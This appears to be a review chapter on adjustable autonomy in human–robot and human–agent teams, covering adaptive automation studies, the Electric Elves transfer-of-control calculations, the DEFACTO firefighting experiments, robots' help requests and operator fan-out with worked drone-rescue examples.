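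| Result for the second half of the mission | No aid | Aid at a fixed time | Aid triggered by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The triggered aid was significantly better than the fixed-time aid for map changes and workload, but not for the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence for giving aid only when a person needs it. However, each of the 16 people flew four missions in the triggered condition, and the software withheld the aid in only four of those 64 missions. In the other 60, the aid came on at the same moment as in the fixed-time condition, so the trigger can hardly have caused a gap of 15 percentage points.

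Air Force experiments summarised in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) raise a similar doubt. Software raised or lowered the automation of an image-analysis task according to the operator's performance. People did better with this changing level than with a constant one, and they preferred it. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, which kept people at high levels, where complacency is more likely. When the researchers made it easier for the software to lower the level, people stayed at lower levels and still worked faster and more accurately than with a constant one.

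In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared changes of autonomy level triggered by performance with changes triggered by the clock, because they suspected that any change might help by refreshing attention. The two groups, 24 people in all, did not differ significantly in performance. The comparison isn't decisive, because the sample was small and the performance-triggered group had more changes of level. Even so, designers should test a complex trigger against a simple timer before adopting it.

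These teams may also have picked the least effective kind of trigger. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of changing automation levels in industry, aviation, drone control and similar work. Triggers based on the operator's state, such as workload, produced the largest gains, followed by triggers based on mission events. Performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects. Johnson suggests that a performance trigger might frustrate an operator who feels able to recover from a small error without help.

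Changing the level of autonomy improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5, compared with fixed automation or manual control. Johnson's pool includes both schemes in which the operator changes the level and schemes in which software does, so these averages support changing levels during a mission but do not show who should change them.

### Leaving every change to the operator

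Delegation schemes leave every choice to the operator but are designed so that each choice covers more. Goodrich and colleagues credit Christopher Miller with bringing the word "playbook" into this field. In the earthquake mission, a play called "search the school" might assign three drones, divide the floors among them and set their routes. The operator could add a restriction, such as keeping drone 3 away from a damaged wall, or take over one drone by hand.

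The main argument for having operators order every change in autonomy is predictability. They should know that a change happened and why, which makes mode confusion less likely. Software that changes the level when an operator is struggling makes it more likely, because the operator then has the least attention to spare for noticing the change.

One argument against leaving the choice to operators is that it gives them more work when they are already busy. Hardin and Goodrich's results support this. Under operator-initiated control, robots sat idle for almost a fifth of the time, partly because operators were busy and partly because they didn't realise that robots had finished.

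In some trials of an Air Force drone experiment, software changed the level of automation for an image-analysis task according to the operators' performance. In other trials, the same operators changed it themselves. When they chose the level, they took slightly longer over the images but were slightly better at noticing changes in a separate task. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating kept them alert.

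Participants' choices also varied with how extraverted they were. Highly extraverted participants picked the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones picked a level at which it needed their consent. If personality affects the choice this strongly, the level in use may depend as much on who is on shift as on what the mission needs.

The evidence on predictability is less direct. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the level themselves. Changes triggered by performance sometimes increased their fatigue and anxiety. These results fit the case for delegation, but they don't show whether people predicted the machine correctly.

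Giving people a choice is not guaranteed to help them. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let some people choose how much an automated system explained to them. Those people used its advice no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

Better controls can reduce the effort of choosing a level of autonomy. The Air Force researchers built an interface that runs from manual flying to spoken plays, and 19 drone operators tried it and thought it promising. An intermediate control let the operator bend a line on the map into the drone's next stretch of flight. Operators usually set a path in less than a minute, which would save about 90% of their attention compared with the estimated time needed to fly the same paths by hand. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) noted how little research existed on people supervising uncrewed vehicles with automated support,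 and ratings and estimates of this kind don't fill that gap.

### Asking before changing

A robot can also propose a change and leave the decision to a person. At the Idaho National Laboratory, a robot kept starting a manoeuvre to free itself when stuck, while users were trying to drive it. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) reports that this caused confusion and a fight for control. The designers changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first.

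A US Army report from November 2025 supports asking operators before handing their tasks to automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on a set of simultaneous cockpit-style tasks. Software estimated the aviators' workload and used the estimate to manage the handover of tasks to automation. The handover was voluntary in some sessions and forced by the software in others. When it was voluntary, the aviators understood the situation much better, relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking it.

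In the same experiment, displays that gave the automation's state and reasons increased workload, and the best results came from voluntary handovers with the plainer display. The aviators weren't supervising robots, but the result probably also applies to an operator with several drones. A short offer to put drone 5 on self-allocation may be more useful than a paragraph justifying it.

A robot can ask an operator to approve a change in its autonomy only when there is time for an answer. A drone about to hit a crane, for example, should avoid it before asking. For slower changes, the countdown in Nam and colleagues' swarm study is a possible compromise, since it gave people a chance to act before the switch and let them reverse it afterwards. But an operator handling another emergency may miss the countdown, so a change that is hard to undo should probably wait for consent.

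With two operators, the designer must also decide which of them may make or approve a change. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 14 pairs of students used eight real robots to move two objects into position. In one condition, one student could only set destinations for the objects, leaving the robots to work out the transport, and the other could only direct robots during the final placement. In the other condition, both students could use either kind of control anywhere.

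Fixed roles left the first student with much less to do than the second. With free choice, the difference in their activity was no longer significant, and the first student felt more involved but also felt a heavier workload. The fixed condition restricted both where people worked and how they controlled the robots, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Free choice also let both students command the same robot. The robot followed the latest command, and the students had to settle the disagreement by talking.

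## Calculating when to hand a decision over and when to take it back

A robot that asks an operator for a decision may get no answer, so its designers must decide how long it waits and what it does next. One detailed method for calculating this comes from the Electric Elves, the office system whose users could set safety constraints. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using this team of software agents for its own staff's chores in June 2000. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents, nine of which were proxies for individual people. Each proxy, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was late, volunteered the user for talks and ordered lunch.

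The Elves had the same problem as drone 5 when it hovers over the flats, though they were not robots. If a Friday could not predict whether its user would make it to a meeting, it could ask. The wait cost was the time the other attendees lost sitting in the meeting room until the user answered.

### A five-minute limit that failed

The first Fridays learned their rules from examples. Whenever a Friday had a decision to make, it recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One tree chose an action, and the other chose between acting and asking.

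At first, a Friday agent that had learned to ask its user would wait indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues turned up for the meeting and wasted their time. The researchers therefore had Friday follow its first decision tree and act if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

This helped, but led to what Scerri and colleagues call "dramatic failures" once the agents ran around the clock. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes ran out and its learned choice was wrong. Another, which had over-generalised from its examples, cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other people invited.

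A longer limit would not have fixed these faults. The weekly meeting suffered because the decision was handed over without considering how badly the agent might decide. The 50 delays came from choosing one step at a time, although a single long postponement would have annoyed people much less.

### Planning the whole sequence in advance

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. With two operators, a drone might follow H₁(3)H₂(5)A, which gives the first operator three minutes and the second five before the drone decides.

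A strategy can also contain a D action, which gains time by changing the team's schedule. For example, a Friday could postpone the meeting, and a planner could send a waiting drone to another task first. The drawback is that each D action disrupts other people's plans.

The old five-minute limit was itself an H(5)A strategy, applied to every decision. Scerri and colleagues instead calculate which sequence has the highest expected utility, meaning its average worth across all possible outcomes. The calculation needs four inputs. The right-hand column gives invented values for a decision in the earthquake mission, where someone must choose a drone to replace the failed Drone 4 and inspect the bridge. A rescue crew can't cross until the inspection is done, and each extra minute of delay does more harm as more crews arrive behind it.

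| Input | Meaning | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality, Qₕ(t) and Qₐ(t) | The expected worth of the human's or the agent's decision at time t, allowing for the chance and cost of mistakes | 10 for the operator, 6 for the planner |
| Response probability, P(t) | How likely a reply is at each moment | Replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so after five minutes on average |
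| Wait cost, W(t) | The total harm to the team if the decision is still unmade at time t | 0.05t² |
| Value V and cost C of a D action | How many minutes it takes off the wait-cost clock, and its price | 5 minutes, at a cost of 1 |

If N(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T, three simple strategies have these expected utilities:

- A: Qₐ(0) − W(0)
- H: ∫₀^∞ P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − W(t)) dt
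- H(T)A: ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − W(t)) dt + N(T) × (Qₐ(T) − W(T))

The integral runs over every moment at which the human might reply. For each moment, it takes the value of the human's decision, subtracts the harm done by waiting until then, and multiplies the result by the chance of a reply at that moment. The last term covers cases in which no reply comes by time T and the agent decides then. The formulas assume that the agent can decide instantly. Scerri and colleagues also assume a deadline after which the harm from waiting stops growing, but the bridge example omits this deadline.

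A D action at time s changes the total cost of a decision made at a later time t from W(t) to

K(t) = W(s) + W(t − V) − W(s − V) + C

The team has already lost W(s). From then on, costs grow as they would have grown V minutes earlier, and the team also pays C. The expected utility of HDHA, in which the human keeps control for a while after the D action before the agent takes over, is therefore

∫₀ˢ P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − W(t)) dt + ∫ₛᵀ P(t) × (Qₕ(t) − K(t)) dt + N(T) × (Qₐ(T) − K(T))

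These signs follow the article's table of formulas. A version of the formula in the article's main text has two of them reversed, which would reward the team for waiting.

### Choosing a drone for the bridge

Suppose the planner has asked the operator which drone to send, and t minutes have passed without a reply. In the next moment, a reply arrives at a rate of 0.2 a minute and would improve the decision by 10 − 6 = 4, so waiting gains 0.8 a minute. The wait cost rises at a rate of 0.1t a minute. Waiting pays as long as

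0.2 × (10 − 6) > 0.1t

The two sides are equal at eight minutes, so the planner should take back control and decide at that point if the operator has not replied. The operator replies within eight minutes about 80% of the time. The decision is worth 9.2 on average, and subtracting the average penalty of 1.2 for waiting leaves 8.0.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A: the planner decides at once | 6.0 |
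| H: wait for the operator indefinitely | 7.5 |
| H(5)A | 7.9 |
| H(8)A | 8.0 |
| H(5)DH(8)A, with a D action costing 1 | 8.2 |

A five-minute limit is almost as good as the best one here because the planner's choice is decent. If that choice were worth only 1, H(5)A would have an expected utility of 6.0, less than waiting indefinitely. The best time to take back control would then be after 18 minutes, with an expected utility of 7.6. Scerri and colleagues explain the Elves' failures in the same way. H(5)A did well when Friday's judgement was about as good as its user's, and very badly when the user's judgement was worth ten times as much.

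The D action in the last row might be a message asking the rescue crew to check some nearby cellars first. The planner sends it after five minutes without a reply. This sets the clock back five minutes, so the wait cost starts again from zero. The expected value is then 8.0, the same as for a new question, compared with about 6.4 if the planner leaves the schedule alone. Both figures ignore the harm already done. The message is worth sending if the disruption costs less than about 1.6.

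### Three results about strategies

Scerri and colleagues prove three lemmas that help a designer rule out strategies without calculating the utility of each one.

Under the first lemma, a strategy should end with the agent deciding if, at some point, the expected loss from leaving the decision with the human indefinitely exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and the agent's. In the bridge example, this is true from the third minute on. Acting at three minutes is better than waiting forever, but the planner does better still by waiting until the eighth minute and then acting.

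The lemma also implies that if the wait cost rises at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because its situation after ten minutes of silence is the same as at the start. If the wait cost of the bridge delay rose by a steady 0.5 a minute, the planner should wait however long the operator takes, but if it rose by a steady 1 a minute, the planner should never ask.

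A time limit therefore makes sense only if the harm from waiting grows at an increasing rate or if a reply becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts. Scerri and colleagues assume a constant chance of reply in their examples and consider this reasonable for people who move around. It is less reasonable after an earthquake, when silence may mean that the message never arrived. If there is initially a one-in-five chance that the planner's question didn't reach the operator, each minute without a reply makes this more likely, and the best time to take back control falls from eight minutes to just under five.

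According to the second lemma, a D action is worth including only if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than its own cost. In the researchers' example, D actions are most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time is wasted if the human is very unlikely to reply and hardly needed if the human is about to reply anyway.

According to the third lemma, any number of D actions can be the best, depending on the costs, reply times and decision qualities. In practice, the number is usually limited because each further delay tends to annoy people more than the last, and because, when costs are accelerating, one delay slows their growth and leaves less for the next to prevent.

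To see how often complicated strategies are worthwhile, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and found the best strategy for each. In 70% of cases, it included more than one transfer of control. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When it grew quickly, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance and then let the agent act. Longer sequences of transfers were useful mainly when the harm grew at a moderate rate.

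### Recalculating as the situation changes

A strategy like H(8)A assumes that the inputs keep the same form. In the office, they changed whenever a user left their desk. The researchers estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their office computer, but an hour on a handheld device. A drone operator's response time might change in a similar way when the operator starts flying drone 2 by hand.

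To handle such changes, Scerri and colleagues turned the model into a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the reward or penalty for reaching it. For a meeting, the state included who had control of the decision, whether that person had replied, the time, the user's location, and when the team expected the user to arrive. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting or announce whether its user would attend. Dividing time finely gave 2,800 states per meeting.

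Value iteration, a standard method, then finds the best action for every state. It repeatedly revises the estimated worth of each state, using the worth of the states that may follow it, until the estimates settle. Because each estimate includes later consequences, the method can choose one long delay over many short ones. The designers also ruled out a fourth postponement of the same meeting by giving it an infinite penalty.

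Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of the resulting plan. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user still isn't there at the starting time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without asking for approval. Unlike a fixed sequence, this plan changes as soon as the user walks into the room or leaves the building.

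Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and for most of them, Friday made at least half of those delays by itself. None of the earlier serious mistakes recurred. This was a before-and-after comparison in the research group that built the system, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with a control group. However, it covers months of real use, which few studies of adjustable autonomy do.

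The users also adapted to their agents. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. In *Electric Elves*, a later article on the project, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

One of the Elves' decisions did not need a Markov decision process. Each week, the agents held an auction to choose a speaker, and software or the team leader had to decide when to stop taking bids. Costs and bidding patterns hardly changed from week to week, so the researchers replaced the process with three lines of code that gave the leader a set time to decide and then let the software do it. On the logs of three past auctions, the short code closed the bidding with 20% to 26% of the time left, and the Markov decision process with 14% to 29%. For a routine choice such as the order in which drones change batteries,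 a well-calculated time limit may be enough.

### Constraints set by users

Users of the Elves sometimes knew things that were missing from the model. They couldn't be expected to rewrite its probabilities, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a menu for setting safety constraints, which could forbid or require an action or a state. Some users banned meetings at lunchtime. If Friday had already told the others whether its user would attend a meeting, another constraint forced it to ask the user five minutes before the meeting.

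The planning method applies prohibitions first, then requirements, and maximises expected utility only among the plans that remain. It also extends prohibitions backwards, so if every action in a state is forbidden, the state and any action that might lead to it are forbidden too.

This goes further than the KAoS enforcers, which step in only when someone gives a forbidden command. A planner that worked backwards from the hospital ban could have turned drone 3 around while it still had enough charge for the detour.

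But the method requires the probability of breaking a prohibition to be exactly zero. That works for a ban on lunchtime meetings, since meetings aren't moved to lunchtime by accident. A gust of wind could push any drone over the hospital, however, so requiring zero probability might forbid taking off at all. For drones, designers would need to replace zero with a small acceptable risk.

Constraints also make planning faster because the computer has fewer possibilities to consider. Combining ten constraints from different users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%. Many possible strategies remained, so the calculation was still necessary.

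### Why the agent asks most at middling costs

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, which is a D action, and counted the states in which the agent's best action was to ask the user. As the penalty increased, the number of these states rose and then fell, so the agent was least autonomous when the penalty was moderate. One might have expected the number to keep rising, because mistakes about D actions are more serious when the penalty is higher.

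Friday can postpone without asking the user when a mistaken delay would do little harm, and it can also rule out postponing without asking when a delay would do great harm. It needs the user's judgement mainly in the cases between, when postponing may or may not be worthwhile.

The number of questions also rose and then fell as the researchers increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but it fell for a different reason. When the penalty is very high, Friday acts alone, even though it may decide badly, because it can't risk a slow reply. A drone that stopped asking for help in an emergency would likewise be short of time rather than confident, and its operator should probably be told which.

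### Fire engines that did worse with a commander

Goodrich and colleagues had plotted how a robot's performance falls with neglect. Scerri and colleagues used their model to redraw those curves and got similar shapes. They chose the model's settings to represent each level of autonomy, so the match is only weak evidence that the model applies to robots. The model also covers only a single agent with a single decision. Some of the same researchers later tested people in charge of a whole team.

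In Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005), in *The DEFACTO System*, three volunteers acted as incident commanders in a simulated city where fires spread from building to building. They had 4, 6 or 10 fire engines, each with a software proxy that could choose fires to fight. The researchers compared four ways of assigning engines:

- The team of proxies makes every assignment.
- The person makes every assignment.
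- Each proxy tries to take on a task by itself and passes it to the person if it can't do it immediately.
- The whole team of proxies tries to place a task, and passes it to the person only if no proxy takes it.

Each volunteer completed 27 runs of 15 minutes each, three for each combination of team size and scheme that involved a person. The measure of success was the number of buildings saved.

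With four engines, the proxies alone saved 50 buildings, and schemes that included a person generally did better. With ten engines, the proxies alone beat every scheme involving the first or third volunteer. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always helped.

When the second or third volunteer was in command, both shared schemes saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four. But the proxies working alone saved more buildings each time the team grew, so the extra engines were useful in themselves.

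To find out why, the researchers counted the orders that each volunteer gave.

| Orders given with 4 / 6 / 10 engines | Person only | Each proxy, then the person | Team of proxies, then the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 91 / 92 / 154 | 118 / 128 / 132 | 104 / 83 / 64 |
| Volunteer 2 | 138 / 129 / 180 | 146 / 144 / 72 | 109 / 120 / 38 |
| Volunteer 3 | 117 / 132 / 152 | 133 / 136 / 97 | 116 / 58 / 57 |

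Schurr and colleagues considered the total numbers of orders comparable for four and six engines, and concluded that the orders had become worse rather than fewer. Several engines at one fire put it out sooner, but under the shared schemes the volunteers sent fewer engines to each fire when they had six than when they had four. This explanation fits most of the table, but it doesn't fully fit the third volunteer, whose orders fell from 116 to 58 when the whole team of proxies tried first.

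*The Future of Disaster Response*, a companion paper by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, extends the expected-utility model to such teams. It assumes that a person decides better than the proxies but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines. As the team grows, the proxies' total contribution keeps rising while the person's levels off, so at some size the proxies do better alone. This agrees with the results for ten engines. The model can't explain the drop at six engines, because it assumes that the quality of a person's decisions doesn't depend on team size.

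The experiment had only three volunteers and three runs per condition, so its numbers should not be used to set the size of a real team. Every run began with the same fires, so the volunteers could learn where to send their engines. The experiment does show that involving a person can make a capable team worse, and that the best scheme can vary with the person and the number of machines.

The study didn't test whether software can pick the right scheme during a mission, since each run used one scheme throughout. The researchers suggest starting by having a person command a small team, comparing the result with that of the proxies alone, and using the difference to estimate the person's decision quality. The drop at six engines suggests that an estimate from a small team may be too high for a larger one. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) later addressed cases where the person and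 the agents make inconsistent decisions.

### Where the numbers would come from

For the Elves, the researchers mostly estimated the inputs themselves. They put average reply times at five minutes, an hour or, for an invitation to give a talk, two days. They assumed a user's decision was worth either about as much as Friday's or about ten times as much, and that the penalty for rescheduling could vary tenfold between meetings. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the system also learned some probabilities, such as how likely a user was to arrive on time.

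Reply times would be the easiest input to measure for a drone team, because every training exercise produces a log of when the software sent a question and when the operator answered. Designers should also record unanswered questions, and what the operator was doing at the time, because averaging only the answered ones overstates how available operators are.

The planner could estimate the wait cost by simulation. It already predicts when the drones will finish, so it can compare how the mission would go if the bridge decision were made now, in five minutes or in ten. That would account for idle drones and late inspections, but people would still have to decide how much a late inspection matters compared with, say, an unsearched school. The same simulation could show how much a D action delays other tasks, but not how much a third change of orders would annoy a rescue crew.

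Decision quality is the hardest input to estimate. Designers could replay past exercises and compare the outcomes of the operator's choices with those of the planner's, but real missions rarely show how the other choice would have turned out. The Elves' model avoided part of the problem by assuming that users' replies were always correct. DEFACTO's experience with volunteers shows that this assumption is risky when people command several machines under pressure.

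The results also depend on how the wait cost grows over time. Scerri and colleagues assumed that it rises exponentially, which heavily penalizes long waits. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they calculated a utility of 14.8 if Friday decided at once, 41.9 if it asked and later took back control, and −277 if it waited indefinitely. With the user away from the department, the utility of waiting indefinitely was about −60 million. These figures reflect the exponential curve more than the meetings themselves. In the bridge example, where the cost rises with the square of time, waiting indefinitely is only 0.5 worse than the best limit.

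Rough estimates may still be good enough to choose a strategy. Suppose an estimated reply rate of 0.2 a minute leads the planner to take back the bridge decision at eight minutes, but the true rate is 0.1. The expected utility falls to 6.3, while the best possible limit, four minutes, would give 6.7. Waiting indefinitely would give zero. Setting a limit therefore protects the team against a bad estimate of how soon people reply, even if the limit is wrong.

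Scerri and colleagues found that small changes to the settings they used for the Elves made little difference to the best actions. From other starting settings, small changes sometimes altered many of those actions, especially when the researchers varied the value of a meeting held without the user. Designers of a drone team could run the same check before a mission by changing each input by half and seeing which decisions move between the drones and the operators. They could then focus on measuring the inputs that affect those decisions, or let the operators settle the doubtful cases with a constraint.

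The calculation also treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues point out that a person handed many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. If the six drones separately calculate that the operator will probably answer within five minutes, and all six ask, their estimates will all be wrong.

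## Routing robots' requests for help to a few operators

Waiting for an operator is only one stage of a help request. The drone must first detect trouble and decide whether a person would handle it better. The request must then reach an operator and wait in a queue until it is answered or expires.

### Deciding whether to ask

Sellner and colleagues worked out the first two stages in detail for three robots at Carnegie Mellon University that assembled a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras, one inserted the beams, and a crane held each connector still, since the connectors could roll. The software split nearly every task into an action and its monitoring, and a person could take over either. For example, when the camera robot lost sight of a marker, a person could aim the camera while the software watched for the marker. When a robot was inserting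 a beam, a person could watch the video and judge whether the beam was in, because the gap was about as small as the robot's measurement error.

Monitoring detected two kinds of failure. In one, something was physically wrong, such as a beam wedged at an angle. In the other, an attempt had run much longer than usual. The software then estimated how long the task would take if the robot made the next attempt:

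p × s + (1 − p) × (f + R)

Here p is the robot's chance of success, given how often it has already failed at this task. A successful attempt takes s seconds on average and a failed one takes f. R is the expected time to finish after another failure, assuming the better party makes each later attempt. The software made the same calculation for the operator and assigned the next attempt to whichever gave the shorter expected time. It based its estimates on records of earlier attempts, and for beginners it extrapolated from their learning curve until they had made 15 to 20 attempts.

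Suppose drone 5 is trying to enter a stairwell. It succeeds half the time on a first attempt and a fifth of the time on a second. A successful attempt takes 30 seconds and a failed one takes 60. The operator always succeeds but needs 100 seconds, including time to look around. If the drone tries once and then asks for help if it fails, the job takes 95 seconds on average, which is less than 100, so it should try first. If that attempt fails, trying again before asking would take another 134 seconds on average, compared with 100 for asking immediately, so it should ask.

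This calculation leaves out the time a robot may have to wait for the operator. If drone 5's expected wait exceeded 170 seconds, a second attempt would be the better choice. Sellner and colleagues acknowledge that their software ignored the operator's other work and could send one person several requests at once. Operators also had difficulty returning a task, because the software repeated the calculation and usually gave the task back to them.

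The researchers compared four strategies. They had to use two project members as operators, because beginners were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training.

| Strategy | Who could start a handover | Time for one side of the frame | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nobody | About 440 seconds | 75% |
| Robots ask for help | Robots | 437–492 seconds | Second lowest |
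| Mixed initiative | Robots and operator | 437–492 seconds | Second highest |
| Remote steering | No handovers, since the operator did everything | 729–911 seconds | 96% |

A few requests for help therefore took little time, but they improved reliability only if the robots detected their own failures. One operator's success rate was no better when the robots could ask for help than when they worked alone. Under mixed initiative, the operator could catch failures that the robots missed, but had to watch the robots constantly. Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, reported a similar pattern, with speed close to that of full autonomy and reliability close to that of remote steering.

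Both schemes that shared the work had about half the workload of remote steering, but the second operator found being on call frustrating. The software favored whoever was faster, so it often interrupted skilled operators and seldom called on weak ones. On a drone team with two operators, the better one could likewise get most of the requests.

### Language-model planners that ask

A planner built on a language model can produce a wrong plan that reads as fluently as a right one, so it needs some basis other than fluency for deciding when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called KnowNo. The planner lists a few possible next actions as a multiple-choice question, and the model assigns each a probability. The robot acts if exactly one option passes a threshold, and otherwise it asks a person.

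The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice cases with known answers. The designers score each case as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, then sort the scores from smallest to largest. With 99 practice cases and a target of 90%, they take the 90th score. If it is 0.7, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3.

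Suppose the model gives drone 5 a probability of 0.45 for searching the north stairwell, 0.40 for the south stairwell and 0.10 for going home. Only the two stairwells pass the threshold, so the drone asks which one to search. Across many such decisions, the options kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, as long as new situations resemble the practice cases. An earthquake could easily put every drone at once in situations that don't resemble them.

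A later paper, *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), tries to reduce needless questions by having the model draw on earlier examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions before it chooses. To extend the method to teams, *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) applies conformal prediction to each robot's own decisions, so that robots that are certain can continue while others ask for help.

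KnowNo measures only the planner's uncertainty. It doesn't compare the robot with a particular operator, as the assembly robots did, or account for how long an answer will take. A drone team would probably need both calculations, since an uncertain drone may still do better making a harmless guess than waiting ten minutes.

### Getting the question to a person

Many teams rely on a central program to deliver requests, but a team can also spread this work among its members. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (Wang, Lewis and Scerri) describes Machinetta, a software package that gives every team member a proxy, much like those of the simulated fire engines in DEFACTO. Each proxy works with its robot or person and coordinates with the other proxies.

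A Machinetta proxy has five modules. One manages coordination, another keeps a record of the situation, and a third determines whether the proxy or its team member should make a given decision. These three work for any task. The other two handle communication with the team member and with other proxies, and designers adapt them to each application.

The proxies allocate work by passing tokens. If a plan requires someone to inspect a bridge, a token representing that role travels from proxy to proxy until it reaches a team member who is capable and available. Proxies make nearly all of these decisions and refer only the key ones to people. For instance, a person asked to enter a burning building should decide whether to accept that role.

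*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) presents a related method for large drone teams with few people. The method puts each decision into a mobile agent, a program that can move between computers. Each agent carries its own transfer-of-control strategy, so it can visit people in turn and make the decision itself if none replies in time.

This design needs no central dispatcher, which is useful when an earthquake has damaged the network. It also treats each coordination task as a separate role, so the software can assess whether that role needs human judgement. But unless the agents share information about which operators are busy, six agents may go to the same operator.

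Operators need to check on robots that haven't asked for help, because a robot that passes a victim without noticing won't send a request. Wang and colleagues had 14 people search a simulated building with three robots, for 20 minutes with robots that explored cooperatively and 20 minutes with robots that stopped after each command. People found more victims with the cooperating robots and switched between robots more often. Across both sessions, the number of switches accounted for about 48% of the variation in victims found. The cooperating robots could also plan their own paths, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation, but it suggests that operators need some time free from answering requests.

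### How many robots one operator can serve

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work alone before its average performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long an operator then needs to bring it back to a level at which it can safely work alone again. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control, which an earlier model by Olsen estimates as

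fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a drone can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 40 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of such drones one operator can handle, is 1 + 600/40 = 16. Whetten and colleagues report that, in practice, staffing has ranged from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

Designers can measure these times by distracting operators. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, interrupted 13 people with arithmetic or a second robot and recorded how the first robot's performance fell and recovered. They used the results to predict how fast a person could work with three robots. The predictions were good except in complex worlds with robots that needed a lot of attention, where operators did better than predicted by using tactics like the zone defence that Goodrich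 and colleagues described.

Fan-out assumes that each robot needs attention exactly when the operator has finished with the last one. Real requests sometimes arrive close together, so robots wait even when the operator has enough time overall. Suppose each robot asks for help every 10 minutes on average, and each answer takes an average of 40 seconds. Every robot then takes up 1/15 of the operator's time, and the utilization with N robots is u = N/15. The standard formula for a single queue gives

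mean wait = 40 seconds × u / (1 − u)

| Robots | Utilization | Mean wait before the operator starts to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 60 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 160 seconds |
| 14 | 93% | 560 seconds |

Going from 12 robots to 14 increases the operator's work by only a sixth but more than triples the wait. With 15 robots, the queue would keep growing.

The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that answer times vary randomly, with many short answers and a few long ones, and that the operator takes requests in order. It also assumes that a robot keeps generating requests while it waits. That fits a drone that flies on after sending a picture for someone to check, but not one that hovers until it gets an answer. If waiting robots generate no new requests, the mean waits are only about 32, 55 and 78 seconds, because the robots in the queue have stopped working and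 can't add to it. With 14 robots, an average of 2.3 would be out of action at any moment.

With a second operator, the two can either divide the robots or share one queue. If each takes seven of the 14 robots, the first formula gives a mean wait of 35 seconds. With a shared queue, the mean wait would be 11 seconds, because neither operator is ever idle while a request waits for the other.

But a shared queue may bring an operator a robot whose surroundings they haven't seen. If this lengthened the average answer from 40 to 50 seconds, the time from request to completed answer would be about 75 seconds with either a shared queue or separate ones. Sellner and colleagues tried to help operators catch up faster by replaying the last few seconds of video and other data when a robot asked for help. More data generally helped people understand the situation, but beyond some point, absorbing it took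 more time than it saved.

Whetten and colleagues tested how much a second operator helps. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, searching a simulated town for bombs and, in a harder version, also for mines. In the harder version, a pair found about 30 mines, compared with 28 for a person working alone. The second person added so little partly because the remaining mines were scattered and harder to find.

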